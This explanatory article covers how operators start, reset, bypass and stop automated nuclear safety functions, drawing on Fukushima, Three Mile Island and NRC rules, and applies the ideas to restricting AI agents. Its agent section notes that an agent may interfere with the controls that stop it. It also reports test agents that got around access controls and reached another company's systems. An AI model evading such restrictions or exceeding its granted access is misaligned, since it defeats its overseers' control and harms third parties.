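# Human override and reversible restriction of automated safety systems and AI agents

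## What an override does and what it leaves in place

An override is a human action that starts, resets, restricts or stops an automated function in place of the function's own logic. Operators of nuclear reactors, chemical plants and aircraft have such controls because designers cannot foresee every condition in which the automation will have to act. Organisations that use AI agents, which are AI models connected to software that lets them act through tools and accounts, now need similar controls. In both settings, the operator takes over one decision, while the automated function remains in place and the rest of the system keeps running.

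Unit 2 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan went through several overrides in the hour after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. The International Atomic Energy Agency's timeline, *Unit 2 Sequence of Events*, puts the earthquake at 14:46 and the reactor's automatic shutdown a minute later. At 14:50 the operators manually started the reactor core isolation cooling system (RCIC), a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam and sends water into the reactor vessel. At 14:51 automatic logic stopped the pump because the water had risen past a limit 5,655 millimetres above the top of the fuel. Too much water in the vessel can spill into the steam pipes. The operators restarted the pump at 15:02, the logic stopped it at the same limit at 15:28, and the operators started it again at 15:39.

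The high-water stop still worked after the operators started the pump manually, and they could start the pump again after it stopped. Two minutes after the last start, the tsunami knocked out the power supply to the controls. The pump kept running, but nobody could adjust it. The control room learned for certain that it was running only in the early hours of the next day, after a crew had waded into the flooded pump room area and read the gauges.

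### Control systems and protection systems

A reactor's control system keeps pressure, water level and power near their intended values during normal operation. A separate protection system uses sensors and logic to detect dangerous conditions and order a safety function, an action that prevents or limits harm. The protection system triggered the shutdown at 14:47 after two of four seismic sensors registered shaking above the set limit. The control rods went in without a decision by anyone in the control room.

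The NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, takes its boundary for the protection system from an engineering standard of 1971. The system begins at the sensors and ends at the input terminals of the devices that do the physical work. Pumps and valves lie beyond that boundary, which is useful for anyone who wants an override, since a hand switch can reach a pump by a route that avoids the sensors altogether. (The NRC (2010) later issued the revised guide in final form.)

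*Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, a set of IAEA design requirements, tells designers to prevent interference between the control and protection systems by separating them, avoiding interconnections or making them functionally independent. If one faulty level gauge fed both systems, the control system might drain the vessel in response to a false high reading while the protection system, using the same reading, detected no problem. Where the systems do share a signal, designers must classify the equipment that carries it as part of the protection system.

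Automated plants still need operators. The IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) argues that designers cannot make plants perfect and can only partly predict how plants and people will behave. As automation takes over the routine work, the operator becomes a "situation manager" who deals with the unexpected. Overrides are one of the operator's main tools for doing this.

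### Four actions, and how they differ from disabling

Initiating a safety function means starting it by hand, as the Unit 2 operators did with RCIC. Under the NRC draft, a manual start of a whole system should perform every action that an automatic start would, including starting the supporting equipment and moving the valves to their correct positions. The operator decides when to start a set of actions that the designers have already chosen.

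A reset clears an order that remains in force after its signal has ended. Engineers often design safety logic to hold orders this way, which they call seal-in, and the RCIC turbine does something similar mechanically. *The cause of RCIC shutdown in Unit 3*, an analysis by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, describes the mechanism. A latch holds the turbine's steam valve open against a spring. A trip signal releases the latch, and the spring shuts the valve, which then stays shut. To reset it, operators close a second valve upstream, use a motor to re-engage the latch, and reopen the upstream valve. They can restart the pump only after these steps.

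RCIC at Unit 3 stopped at 11:36 on 12 March, after some twenty hours of running. The operators reset the valve and tried to restart the pump, but the latch released at once. After an inspection found nothing broken, they reset the valve again and got the same result. TEPCO thinks high pressure in the turbine's exhaust was the most likely cause. Nobody recorded the pressure at the moment of the trip, but eleven minutes earlier it was 0.25 megapascals, and the trip limit was 0.29. If TEPCO is right, each reset cleared the latch but did not remove the cause of the trip. The rest of the automation also remained in place, and at 12:35 a second pump, the high-pressure coolant injection system (HPCI), started automatically because the water had fallen too low.

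Restricting a function temporarily keeps it, or one of the signals that can trigger it, from acting. Low pressure in a reactor's main steam line can mean a broken pipe, so in some plants it triggers safety injection, the emergency pumping of water into the reactor. Pressure also falls when operators deliberately cool a reactor down. An NRC inspection account describes a control that lets them block the low-pressure signal during a planned cooldown. The block affects only that signal, and operators can still start the injection pumps by hand. This kind of restriction is called a bypass, and rules govern when operators may apply one and how the control room must display it.

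An override can stop a safety function that is already running. Unit 1 at Fukushima had isolation condensers, tanks of water that cool the reactor's steam and return it as liquid. The IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events* reports that both started automatically at 14:52, when pressure passed 7.13 megapascals. By 15:03 the pressure had dropped to about 4 megapascals and the reactor was cooling faster than the permitted 55°C an hour. The operators stopped both condensers by closing their return valves. For the next half hour they used only one condenser, opening its valve when pressure reached about 7 megapascals and closing it at about 6.

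That stop had a good reason and followed procedure. The NRC draft likewise accepts that an operator may interrupt a protective sequence when procedure directs it, for instance after verifying that a false signal started the sequence. Verifying this is the hard part. The NRC's *Inadvertent Actuation of Safety Injection in PWRs* (pressurised water reactors) warns that repeated false starts may condition operators to end the injection and reset the signal without checking whether the reactor needs the water.

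Designers treat starting and stopping a safety function differently because a needless start usually just wastes money and wears equipment, while a needless stop can lead to the loss of the reactor. A US Department of Energy standard that covers fusion facilities (DOE, 1996) calls for a manual start on every safety function, including automatic ones. It provides for manual interruption or adjustment of only selected automatic actions.

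Disabling, unlike restriction, removes a function until someone repairs or reinstalls it, as when a maintenance crew takes a pump apart. The distinction is less clear in practice. The NRC's *Reactor Scram and Specified System Actuations* (2005), an event notice from the Cooper nuclear plant in the United States, describes how the high-pressure coolant injection (HPCI) system started automatically after the water level dropped. The operators later put it in "pull-to-lock", a switch position that holds equipment off until someone moves the switch back, and the plant reported the system as unavailable. This counts as a restriction because moving the switch back ends it. But while the switch stays there, low water will not start the pump, and the plant is no better protected than if the pump had been taken apart. The two cases differ in how much it takes to restore the function and whether anyone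 will be in a position to do it.

### What "reversible" can mean

People who call an override reversible may mean that someone can lift the restriction, that the system can return to its earlier state, or that someone can undo the effects in the world. An override can meet one of these conditions and fall far short of another, as happened at Unit 1.

At 15:34 the operators closed the condenser valve again. They had already reopened it three times that afternoon, so closing it was reversible by any ordinary standard. At 15:37 the tsunami cut the power. The valve needed power to open, so the operators could no longer reverse the closure. The lamps that showed the valve's position also went dark, and for a while nobody could tell whether it was still closed.

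Around 18:18 some of the lamps came back on and showed that the valve the operators had closed was still shut, and that a second valve, normally open, had also shut. According to the IAEA, the operators inferred that the loss of control power had triggered a signal to isolate the condenser, possibly through the circuit that detects broken pipes. They opened both valves. Steam came out of the condenser's exhaust briefly, then stopped. The operators could not tell whether other valves inside the containment had closed, the tank had run dry, or a pipe had broken, and at 18:25 they closed the first valve again. They had lifted the restriction but could not confirm that the cooling system had returned to its earlier state.

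Meanwhile the reactor had been losing water. A gauge that worked briefly at 16:42 showed the level 2,530 millimetres above the fuel. Fourteen minutes later the reading had dropped off the bottom of the scale, at 1,930 millimetres. At 17:15 the site's technical staff estimated that the fuel would be uncovered in an hour. The estimate could have been wrong in either direction, but by that estimate the fuel was already uncovered when the valves opened at 18:18, and restoring cooling could not repair any fuel that had overheated.

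At Unit 3, the operators shut HPCI down by hand at 2:42 on 13 March. Attempts to restart it failed, according to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. According to TEPCO, the batteries had been showing signs of depletion since the previous evening. Operators can lose the ability to lift a restriction without any warning from the switch.

The same distinctions apply to software. If a company withdraws an AI agent's permission to pay suppliers, it can grant that permission again in a minute. It can probably recover the accounts the agent edited, if it kept backups. It may never recover money the agent sent to the wrong recipient. A control panel may accurately label the permission "reversible", but the company can infer little from that label about whether it will get the money back.

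### The parts of an AI agent

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as an AI model and software called a harness. The model takes in text and other material and produces output, which may include a request for an action. The harness passes that request to a tool and returns the result. Tools are the programs through which the agent acts, such as a search function, a file editor, or a maintenance database. Many require a credential, such as a password or a digital key, before they accept a request.

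A model by itself therefore changes nothing in a plant or a bank account. If it outputs a request for a new temperature setting, the setting changes only when the harness forwards the request and the receiving system accepts the credential. An operator can restrict the agent at either step, through permissions enforced by software outside the model. According to the article, telling an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use its tools.

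On this description, the harness both connects the model to its tools and determines which actions the agent can take. Nuclear designers would want separate equipment for those two jobs, for the reason the faulty gauge illustrates. Credentials that a separate system checks come closer to that arrangement, because a fault in the harness does not automatically defeat them.

A larger difference is that a plant operator who blocks a signal or stops a pump is overriding the safeguard, while the operator of an agent is usually restricting the thing that the safeguards exist to contain. The danger therefore lies in imposing the restriction in a plant, but in lifting it for an agent. A plant's rules make it awkward to restrict a safety function and easy to restore it. For an agent, it is generally better if the restriction is quick to impose and slow to lift, with somebody checking before it is lifted.

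An agent may itself perform a protective task, such as watching a network for intrusions, in which case whoever stops it removes a safeguard, much as the Unit 1 operators did. A person who approves an action that the harness had blocked also overrides a safeguard. Restricting an agent also poses a difficulty that plant engineers did not face. Unlike a pump, an agent may be able to interfere with the controls that stop it, because it acts through software and its restrictions are software too. Homeland Security Newswire reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally got around controls on their access and reached another company's systems.

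### Fixed logic and changing behaviour

The logic at Unit 2 stopped the pump at 5,655 millimetres at 14:51. The operators overrode it by restarting the pump, and at 15:28 the logic stopped the pump again at the same limit. The limit had not changed because the circuit could not record the restart or respond to it.

An agent's behaviour can change within a single task, because the model's output depends on what it has read so far. An instruction, a file or an error message from a tool can alter what the agent does next without changing the model itself. Behaviour can also change between tasks through stored memory, when the harness saves notes and gives them to the model later. Finally, a developer can change behaviour by retraining the model, which adjusts its internal numerical values and affects every later task that uses the new version.

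How to reverse a change in an agent depends on where the change is stored. Ending the task discards what the agent read during it, unless some of that was saved to memory. Removing a stored note is simple once someone knows which note is responsible, but finding that note may be difficult. After retraining, a developer can return to an earlier version of the model if they kept one.

An override can itself enter any of these channels. The message that an action has been refused is text that the agent may read, the harness may save, and a developer may later train on. The agent may then respond differently to the same restriction the second time, whereas plant engineers can test the high-water stop today and expect the same response next month, as long as the parts are sound. It is an open question whether the controls engineers developed for that kind of logic also suit agents. The answer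 may differ between a credential, which works outside the model, and an instruction, which has to work through it.

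## Starting a safety function by hand and resetting it

Safety injection runs on fixed logic of this kind. Several stages separate a falling pressure reading from a running pump, and an operator can intervene at more than one of them.

### From sensor to pump

The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes the stages for a Westinghouse pressurised water reactor. The protection system has four independent sets of equipment, called divisions. Four sensors measure each important quantity, such as the pressure in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure. The electronics compare each reading with a setpoint, the value at which the function should start. A reading beyond the setpoint counts as one vote, and two votes out of four start the function. Each division counts the votes twice, using duplicate logic.

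Voting guards against both missed starts and false starts. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real pressure drop and the same chance of reporting a false one. The two-of-four rule misses a real drop only if at least three sensors miss it, which has a probability of 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about 4 in a million. A false start needs at least two false reports, which has a probability of about 6 in 10,000. If one vote were enough, the system would almost never miss a real drop, but it would start falsely about 4 times in 100.

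These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If one technician miscalibrates all four in the same way, the arithmetic no longer holds.

The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells reviewers to expect a computer-based system to count a visibly failed sensor as a vote to start the safety function, so that one more vote is enough. If an operator has already bypassed that sensor's channel, the rule becomes two votes out of the remaining three.

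Once the vote passes, a single order in the AP1000 shuts down the reactor, stops the main coolant pumps, opens valves on tanks of emergency water and closes pipes that lead out of the containment building. Further logic turns the order into a command for each component, and a power stage raises the weak electronic signal to a voltage high enough to operate switches and valves. In most older pressurised water reactors, one of those switches starts an injection pump. The AP1000 needs no pump at this stage, because the cold water in the tanks is denser than the hot coolant and sinks into the circuit once the valves open.

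### The latch

Injection tends to remove the signal that started it. Water enters, pressure recovers, and the sensors go back to normal. If the pumps simply followed the sensors they would now stop, and with a broken pipe the pressure would fall again. Seal-in prevents this by giving the logic a memory:

*ordered now = automatic signal OR manual button OR (ordered before AND NOT reset)*

The table applies the rule to a series of moments.

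| Moment | Automatic signal | Manual button | Ordered before | Reset pressed | Ordered now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | off | off | no | no | no |
| Pressure falls | on | off | no | no | **yes** |
| Pressure recovers | off | off | yes | no | **yes** |
| Pressure falls again and the operator presses reset | on | off | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Pressure recovers and the operator presses reset | off | off | yes | yes | no |
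| Operator presses the start button | off | on | no | no | **yes** |
| Operator releases the start button | off | off | yes | no | **yes** |

The manual button is combined with the automatic signal by an OR, so neither the sensors nor the logic can block it. Reset acts only on the memory, so in this simple version of the latch, pressing it has no effect while the automatic signal is on.

The AP1000's controls add to the difference between starting and resetting. An operator can start the whole set of actions in all four divisions by pressing either of two buttons. The operator must use a separate control to reset each division, and the reset takes effect only after a preset delay.

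Designers do make starting harder where a needless start would do damage. The AP1000 reactor can lower its pressure by opening a series of valves, which releases coolant into the containment. An operator must use two controls at the same time to start this by hand. The final set of valves also stays shut until pressure has fallen far enough or the logic has ordered the earlier sets to open. A separate device in each division blocks these valves until one of the emergency tanks starts to drain, and operators can lift that block with a switch.

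### What the standard and the guide require

Two documents govern manual starts in American plants. IEEE Standard 603, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is binding on plants whose applications date from May 1999 or later. Regulatory Guide 1.62 describes a method that the NRC's staff will accept for meeting the rules on manual starts, but a plant may propose another.

According to the NRC's summary in the 2008 draft of the guide, the standard requires controls in the control room that can start every automatic protective action, division by division. Starting an action by hand should take few separate movements and little equipment. No single failure may defeat the manual controls. Once started, by hand or automatically, the sequence should run to completion.

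The guide goes back to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. AEC (1973) asked for a system-level control, whether or not there were also individual switches for each pump and valve. The commission rejected an argument that the individual switches were enough because they used the least equipment. Someone using them one by one might start a pump without its supporting systems, leave a valve in the wrong position, or do things in the wrong order.

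AEC also wanted the manual and automatic paths to share as little as possible, preferably only the final switches and the equipment itself, because an operator is most likely to need the manual path when the automatic one has failed. In a digital plant, a single software fault could disable all four divisions at once. The 2008 draft therefore tells designers to connect the manual controls downstream of the digital system's outputs.

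Charles Brown, who chaired the advisory meeting recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009), compared this with putting a switch in the power line to the control rods, which needs nothing else to work. He also explained that the revised guide calls for separate manual controls for each division because, if one switch served all four, its failure alone could prevent a manual start. Separate controls require more wiring and more movements by the operator.

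In the final draft, the NRC staff removed the sentence about minimum shared equipment and covered the matter under a new position on diversity, meaning the use of different kinds of equipment for the same job. Brown was concerned that the habit of keeping things simple might be lost too, although under the guide a manual start should still depend on a minimum of equipment. In the AP1000, the manual and automatic paths share equipment because the system-level buttons feed into each division's logic, which the automatic path also uses. Westinghouse provides a separate, diverse system as a backup.

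### Salem and Davis-Besse

On 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey was starting up at about 12 per cent power. At 00:21, low water in a steam generator, where the reactor's heat boils water for the turbine, set off an automatic shutdown signal. Power to the control rods runs through two circuit breakers in series, and opening either one drops the rods into the core, but neither opened. An operator triggered the shutdown by hand about 30 seconds later, and the rods fell. The delay did no damage at such low power.

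The manual trip worked because it also operated a second part of the same breakers. Each breaker had a device that should release when it loses voltage, and the automatic signal relied on that device alone. The NRC's Generic Letter 83-28, issued later that year, attributed the failure to sticking in these devices. The manual switch cut the same voltage, but it also energised a second coil that forced the breaker open. The two paths could safely share the breakers only because the manual trip did not depend on the part that stuck. Both breakers failed together from the same cause, which also shows the limit of the voting arithmetic.

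Three days earlier, the automatic trip had failed at the same unit. Nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal arrived, and the reactor had shut down as expected. A successful override can hide a failure of the automation it replaces, so someone has to check afterwards which of the two caused the shutdown.

The NRC then required the automatic signal to energise the second coil as well. This makes the automatic trip more reliable, but it also means that the automatic and manual paths share one more part. I think most engineers would accept that trade-off, since the breaker now has two ways to open whether the trip is automatic or manual.

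At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the manual control itself caused trouble. NUREG-1154, the NRC's investigation report, describes how the plant lost its main supply of water to the steam generators early on the morning of 9 June 1985. The reactor tripped at 1:35. Without that water, the reactor cannot remove its heat in the normal way, and a backup supply called auxiliary feedwater should take over. At about 1:41, as the water level dropped, an operator decided to start the backup by hand.

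The operator meant to signal low water but pressed the wrong pair of buttons, signalling low steam pressure, which indicates a broken steam pipe. The logic responded as designed for two broken pipes, isolating both steam generators and shutting off the auxiliary feedwater he wanted. Both auxiliary pumps then tripped because they were turning too fast.

Operators recognised the mistake within about a minute and reset the system, but two of the valves that had closed did not reopen. Staff went into the plant, opened the valves by hand and restarted the pumps. The steam generators had almost boiled dry by the time feedwater returned, about 12 minutes after the wrong buttons were pressed. The reactor's fuel was undamaged.

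A system-level button is valuable because one press starts the whole safety function, but this also makes a wrong press more serious. Individual pump and valve switches would have made this mistake less likely, but a slow or incomplete start more likely. The incident also shows that a reset may not undo the effects of a wrong command. The operators cleared the command almost at once, but the valves stayed where it had put them.

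### What a reset should and should not do

A reset can also move equipment that operators want left in place. This danger is more common than the one at Davis-Besse, where operators wanted equipment to move after the reset. On 7 November 1979, the owner of the North Anna plant in Virginia reported that pressing the safety injection reset had moved some ventilation dampers out of their emergency positions. The NRC's *Engineered Safety Feature (ESF) Reset Controls* (1980), better known as Bulletin 80-06, lists the findings from a closer review of the circuits.

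Pressing reset would open the dampers that sealed the control room's ventilation. Another reset would let air bypass the filters in an area that housed safety equipment. Resetting would also reopen a set of valves that had closed after a high-radiation alarm. Each component held its safety position only while the system-level order was active, so clearing the order released it. An operator who pressed reset to regain control of one pump could have opened a path for radioactive air to enter.

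North Anna's spray pumps had a different fault. A timer was meant to start them about three minutes after the order, but if someone pressed reset before the timer ran out, the pumps never started. Equipment can hold its emergency position only once it has reached that position, and these pumps had not yet started. A minimum delay before reset, like the AP1000's, prevents this if it is longer than the slowest timer.

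The NRC found similar circuits at two other plants, Surry Unit 1 and Beaver Valley, which had the same engineering firm. It then told every operating plant to check its detailed wiring drawings, because simplified logic diagrams might not match what had been built. Plants also had to test the installed equipment by removing the signal, pressing reset, and seeing whether anything moved, and they had 90 days to report.

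The remedy is a second latch at the component. In the AP1000, each valve or other component latches in its own emergency position when the order arrives. Resetting the system-level order only lets the operator move components, and each movement requires a further action. The AP1000 also has a separate latch for the order that leads to depressurisation, so clearing the general order does not cancel the depressurisation order.

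Factories use the same principle. The machinery-safety clause *5.2.2 Manual reset function* requires a reset to be a separate, deliberate act that does not by itself start motion or create a hazard. A machine that restarted the moment a worker cleared the stop could injure anyone still reaching into it.

The simple latch can also keep operators from taking control of individual components after a real pipe break. Pressure can stay low long after the pumps have done their first job, which keeps the automatic signal on, and reset has no effect while that signal is on. The AP1000 solves this by letting the reset block the automatic signal if the reactor's trip breakers are open, as they are after any shutdown. The block ends automatically when the breakers close again.

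Operators gain control this way but give up some protection. If pressure falls again while the breakers are open, this signal will not restart the safety functions. Other signals, such as low water in the pressuriser, can still open the emergency tanks, and in older Westinghouse plants the manual start button still works during the block. But once the operators have pressed the button marked "reset", they must notice a relapse that the logic would previously have detected for them.

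Some safety functions can end without a person stopping them. When engineers voted on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603, some asked whether its requirement for deliberate operator action ruled out automatic stops. The institute amended the text to separate controlling a function, which can include stopping it, from returning the safety system to normal. A pump may therefore stop automatically when the water is high enough, and the system can remain ready to restart it. For one reactor design, the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* makes manual reset the rule for safety orders and allows automatic reset only where designers can justify it.

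*Resetting Protective Devices*, a guide to operating practice, advises operators to understand why a safety function started and correct the cause before resetting it. That is good advice when there is time, but the operators at Fukushima's Unit 3 could hardly have waited for a full explanation while their reactor was losing water.

### Three Mile Island

The worst known consequence of ending a safety function early was the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Just after 4:00 on 28 March 1979, the plant lost feedwater and the reactor tripped. A relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened as it should have, but then stuck open. Coolant escaped through it and the pressure fell. Two minutes into the accident, high-pressure injection started automatically, delivering about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute.

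About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut down one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water level in the pressuriser was rising, and he had been trained to avoid filling it completely, because a full pressuriser can no longer cushion changes in pressure. But the level was high because of the leak at the top and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit, and the reactor as a whole was running short of water. Operators did not isolate the leak for more than two hours. By then the fuel was uncovered, and about half the core melted.

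The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on through the early stages. The automatic start had worked correctly. The cutback was easy to reverse, since the operators could have turned the flow back up at any time with the same controls, but they left it in place because they believed it was right.

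Within weeks the NRC replaced that judgement with measured conditions. Bulletin 79-05A, of April 1979, applied to plants of the same make. If low pressure had started high-pressure injection, operators had to leave it running until one of two conditions held:

- Both low-pressure injection pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
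- High-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the coolant in all the main pipes was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the existing pressure.

If operators stopped injection and could not keep that 50-degree margin, they had to start it again.

The temperature margin directly addresses the mistake. Water well below its boiling point cannot be filling the circuit with steam bubbles, so a high level in the pressuriser is then a fairly reliable sign that the circuit is full of water. The restart rule is as important because it calls for reversing the decision to stop the pumps if later readings warrant it. The operators at Three Mile Island had kept to their decision for hours.

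### Should operators be locked out?

Operators should be able to interrupt a safety function, even though a long enough lock against doing so would have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island. The operators there cut the flow back two and a half minutes after it began, and a lock of, say, five minutes would only have postponed the same decision. The lock would have to last until the plant was demonstrably safe, and in too many cases the safety function itself becomes dangerous before then.

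Cold injection water chills the inner wall of the reactor vessel while the pressure stretches it. In an old vessel that radiation has made brittle, the combination could start a crack. The NRC recognised this danger in Bulletin 79-06A, issued nine days after 79-05A. The agency told operators not to override automatic safety functions unless leaving them running would make the plant unsafe, and gave a threat to the vessel as an example.

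Injection can also feed a leak. In January 1982 a tube burst in a steam generator at the Ginna plant in New York, and reactor coolant began to flow through it into the steam system. The leak continued while injection kept the reactor's pressure up, and the operators ran the injection pumps for more than an hour. The steam generator filled, its safety valve lifted, and radioactive steam and water escaped outdoors. The release was small. The remedy was to stop the pumps sooner, which a strict lock would have prevented.

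Ordinarily, a protective device stops a pump that shows signs of a fault. The NRC's *Issue 110 equipment protective devices engineered safety features* explains that an emergency signal bypasses most of these devices, so that a minor fault cannot stop a pump the reactor needs. A bypassed device only sounds an alarm in the control room, leaving the operator to decide whether to stop the pump. The operator may prefer to stop a failing pump while another can do the work. If a lock prevented this, the operator would hear the alarm but could not stop the pump to prevent damage.

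The injection pumps also have to change water sources. They first draw from a tank, and when it empties they must draw from the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment. At some plants operators make this switch by hand, and the NRC has its reviewers check that there is enough time to do so. Operators at these plants must be able to intervene in a running safety function to keep the pumps supplied.

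The argument for locking operators out is stronger where they might stop a safety function without a measured reason. A circuit could block them from reducing injection until the temperature margin was met. This would have prevented the cutback at Three Mile Island, and it could still have let operators stop the pumps at Ginna once the margin was met. But the circuit would depend on temperature and pressure sensors that an accident might damage, and it would need exceptions for the vessel, a failing pump, and the empty tank. The NRC's bulletins left those exceptions to trained people following written conditions, which gives less protection than a lock against their mistakes but is much safer if the circuit is wrong.

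## Restricting a safety function for a limited time

The block that keeps low pressure from starting safety injection during a planned cooldown is an operating bypass. Operators may apply an operating bypass only in a particular plant state, and a measured plant condition ends it. Plants also need maintenance bypasses, which take one channel (a sensor and its electronics) out of the vote while technicians test or repair it. A maintenance bypass usually lasts until someone finishes the work and removes it.

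### The operating bypass

A typical Westinghouse reactor runs at about 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi), or 15.4 megapascals, and injection starts automatically when pressure falls to about 1,850 psi. The protection system lets operators block injection only when at least two of three pressure channels read below about 1,985 psi. Engineers call this type of measured condition a permissive. As pressure falls, operators have a window of about 135 psi to press the block buttons before the injection pumps start.

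The block has a memory, as seal-in does, but losing the permissive erases it:

*blocked now = permissive met AND (block pressed OR blocked before) AND NOT unblock pressed*

When operators raise the pressure past 1,985 psi on the way back to power, the block ends automatically. If pressure later falls again, the signal works normally unless someone blocks it again.

If plant conditions change so that a bypass is no longer permissible, IEEE 603 requires the safety system to remove the bypass, restore the permissive conditions or start the safety function. Under the NRC's 2007 review guidance, the operator must also have no role in the removal. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-B Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015), a draft that covers the standard for older plants, has the same rule.

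Under both documents, the operator may act to prevent a needless start. During a warm-up, for example, the permissive also restores the injection signal for low steam-line pressure, and injection starts if the steam lines are still below their own limit. Operators therefore have to raise steam pressure above that limit before the reactor's pressure passes 1,985 psi. Because the signal returns automatically, operators can't forget to remove the bypass, but they still have to prepare the plant for the signal's return.

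The 2007 guidance is more cautious about equipment that moves by itself. When a computer-based protection system restarts after a power loss, it should leave pumps and valves in their predefined state until an operator or a valid safety signal moves them. A safety signal may therefore come back into force automatically.

A block can also leave much of the protection in place. When Westinghouse operators block the low steam-pressure signal, the logic enables another signal that closes the main steam valves if steam pressure drops quickly. A burst pipe would lower the pressure fast enough to trigger it, while a planned cooldown would not. High pressure in the containment can also still start injection.

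Reactors built by Combustion Engineering, another American manufacturer, avoid a full block for most of the cooldown. Operators lower the low-pressure setpoint in steps, keeping it no more than about 400 psi below the current pressure, so a large leak can still start injection. When pressure rises again, the setpoint automatically rises with it. Under the NRC's draft on older plants, automatic action must similarly ensure that a stricter setpoint applies when a plant needs one, such as when it runs with a coolant pump out of service.

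The permissive prevents operators from blocking the low-pressure signal at full pressure, when they would have no good reason to do so. It cannot distinguish a leak from a planned cooldown, because both lower the pressure through the same 135 psi window. If an operator pressed the block buttons in that window during a leak, the low-pressure signal would not start the pumps. Once the pressure is low enough to permit a block, the plant depends on operators knowing whether they caused the drop.

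### Taking one channel out of four

Technicians who need to work on a pressure channel can either bypass it, so that it casts no vote, or put it in trip, so that it always votes to start the safety function. With one channel bypassed, the vote misses a real drop in pressure if at least two of the three remaining channels miss it. At the earlier error rate of 1 in 100 for each channel, the probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000.

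| State of the channels | Votes needed | Chance of missing a real drop | Chance of a false start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four in service | 2 of 4 | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| One bypassed | 2 of 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| One in trip | 1 of 3 | 1 in a million | 3 in 100 |
| Two bypassed | 2 of 2 | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Compared with keeping all four channels in service, bypassing one makes a missed start about 75 times as likely and a false start half as likely. Putting that channel in trip instead makes a missed start less likely but a false start about 50 times as likely. While the channel is in trip, a technician who bumps the wrong cabinet can start the injection pumps at full power.

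The fourth channel exists largely so that a plant can bypass one channel and still start the function with the remaining two if another fails. IEEE 603 requires a system to keep its safety function during a maintenance bypass, even if a single failure occurs. It makes an exception for designs with only two channels, if their owners can demonstrate acceptable reliability by other means. In a three-channel plant, bypassing one channel leaves two that must both work, so such plants typically put a faulty channel in trip instead and accept the greater risk of a false start.

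The plant's technical specifications, which are conditions of its licence, set how long a channel may stay out of service and what the staff must do if they exceed that time. According to the NRC, only qualified staff should be able to bypass a channel, and they need the control room operator's permission. In digital plants, a network connection or a maintenance laptop can give the same access as a key to the cabinet, so the agency's reviewers also check electronic access.

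### The NRC's proposal to update the standard

The figures in the table hold only if the channels fail independently. A software fault or bad calibration common to all of them would make the fourth channel worthless. Unlike the 1991 edition, the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 has a clause on such common-cause failures, but American rules still require the 1991 edition for applications filed since May 1999.

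In December 2025 the NRC proposed to adopt the newer edition. Its *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) would make only the first sentence of the new clause binding. That sentence requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The NRC would treat the rest of the clause as guidance, and applicants could use other methods, including ones that weigh how likely such a failure is and how much harm it would do. The rule would apply to new reactor designs and to licence amendments at existing plants, but it would not change which systems operating plants' safety reports cover.

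The proposal was not yet in force in early October 2026. Comments closed on 17 February. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a February schedule, listed the final rule for 26 October. By 1 September the expected date had moved to 30 October, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The rule would take effect 30 days after publication, so late November is the earliest likely date. The NRC is also reviewing its regulations under an executive order of May 2025 and says this work could bring further revisions.

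The 2018 edition keeps separate requirements for operating and maintenance bypasses, so the distinction between them should survive the change.

### Showing the operator that a bypass is on

At Three Mile Island, the backup feedwater pumps started automatically within the first minute of the accident, but two closed valves stopped the water from reaching the steam generators. Staff had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had indicator lights for both valves, but a maintenance tag hung over one. An operator noticed the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. The presidential commission concluded that this delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the operators' confusion.

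Regulatory Guide 1.47, which the Atomic Energy Commission issued in 1973 and the NRC revised in 2010, addresses this kind of hidden restriction. It recommends a control room indicator that comes on automatically when someone bypasses a safety system or deliberately makes it inoperable, rather than relying on a written record alone. The indicator should show the effect on the whole system, so that the operator does not have to work out from a list of valve positions whether injection is available.

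Disabling supporting equipment can also disable a safety function. If someone shuts off the cooling water to an injection pump's motor, the pump may start on demand and then overheat. The indicator for the injection system should therefore come on, even though nobody has touched the pump.

The guide limits automatic indication to bypasses that affect a redundant part of a safety system, that staff expect to use more than once a year, and that occur while the plant needs the system. For rarer bypasses, operators should be able to switch the indicator on by hand. This saves wiring for events that may never happen, but operators have to remember to switch on the indicator for the bypasses they know least. IEEE 603 also exempts operating bypasses from the requirement for continuous indication, which is easier to justify because the permissive removes them even if nobody notices they are on.

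A bypass indicator lights only for the bypass methods its designers connected to it, so it might stay dark if a technician bypasses a channel with a temporary wire. The NRC does not accept test procedures that require adding temporary wires or disconnecting existing ones while the reactor is at power. It expects designers to build in a proper way to trip or bypass each function.

### Overrides in chemical plants

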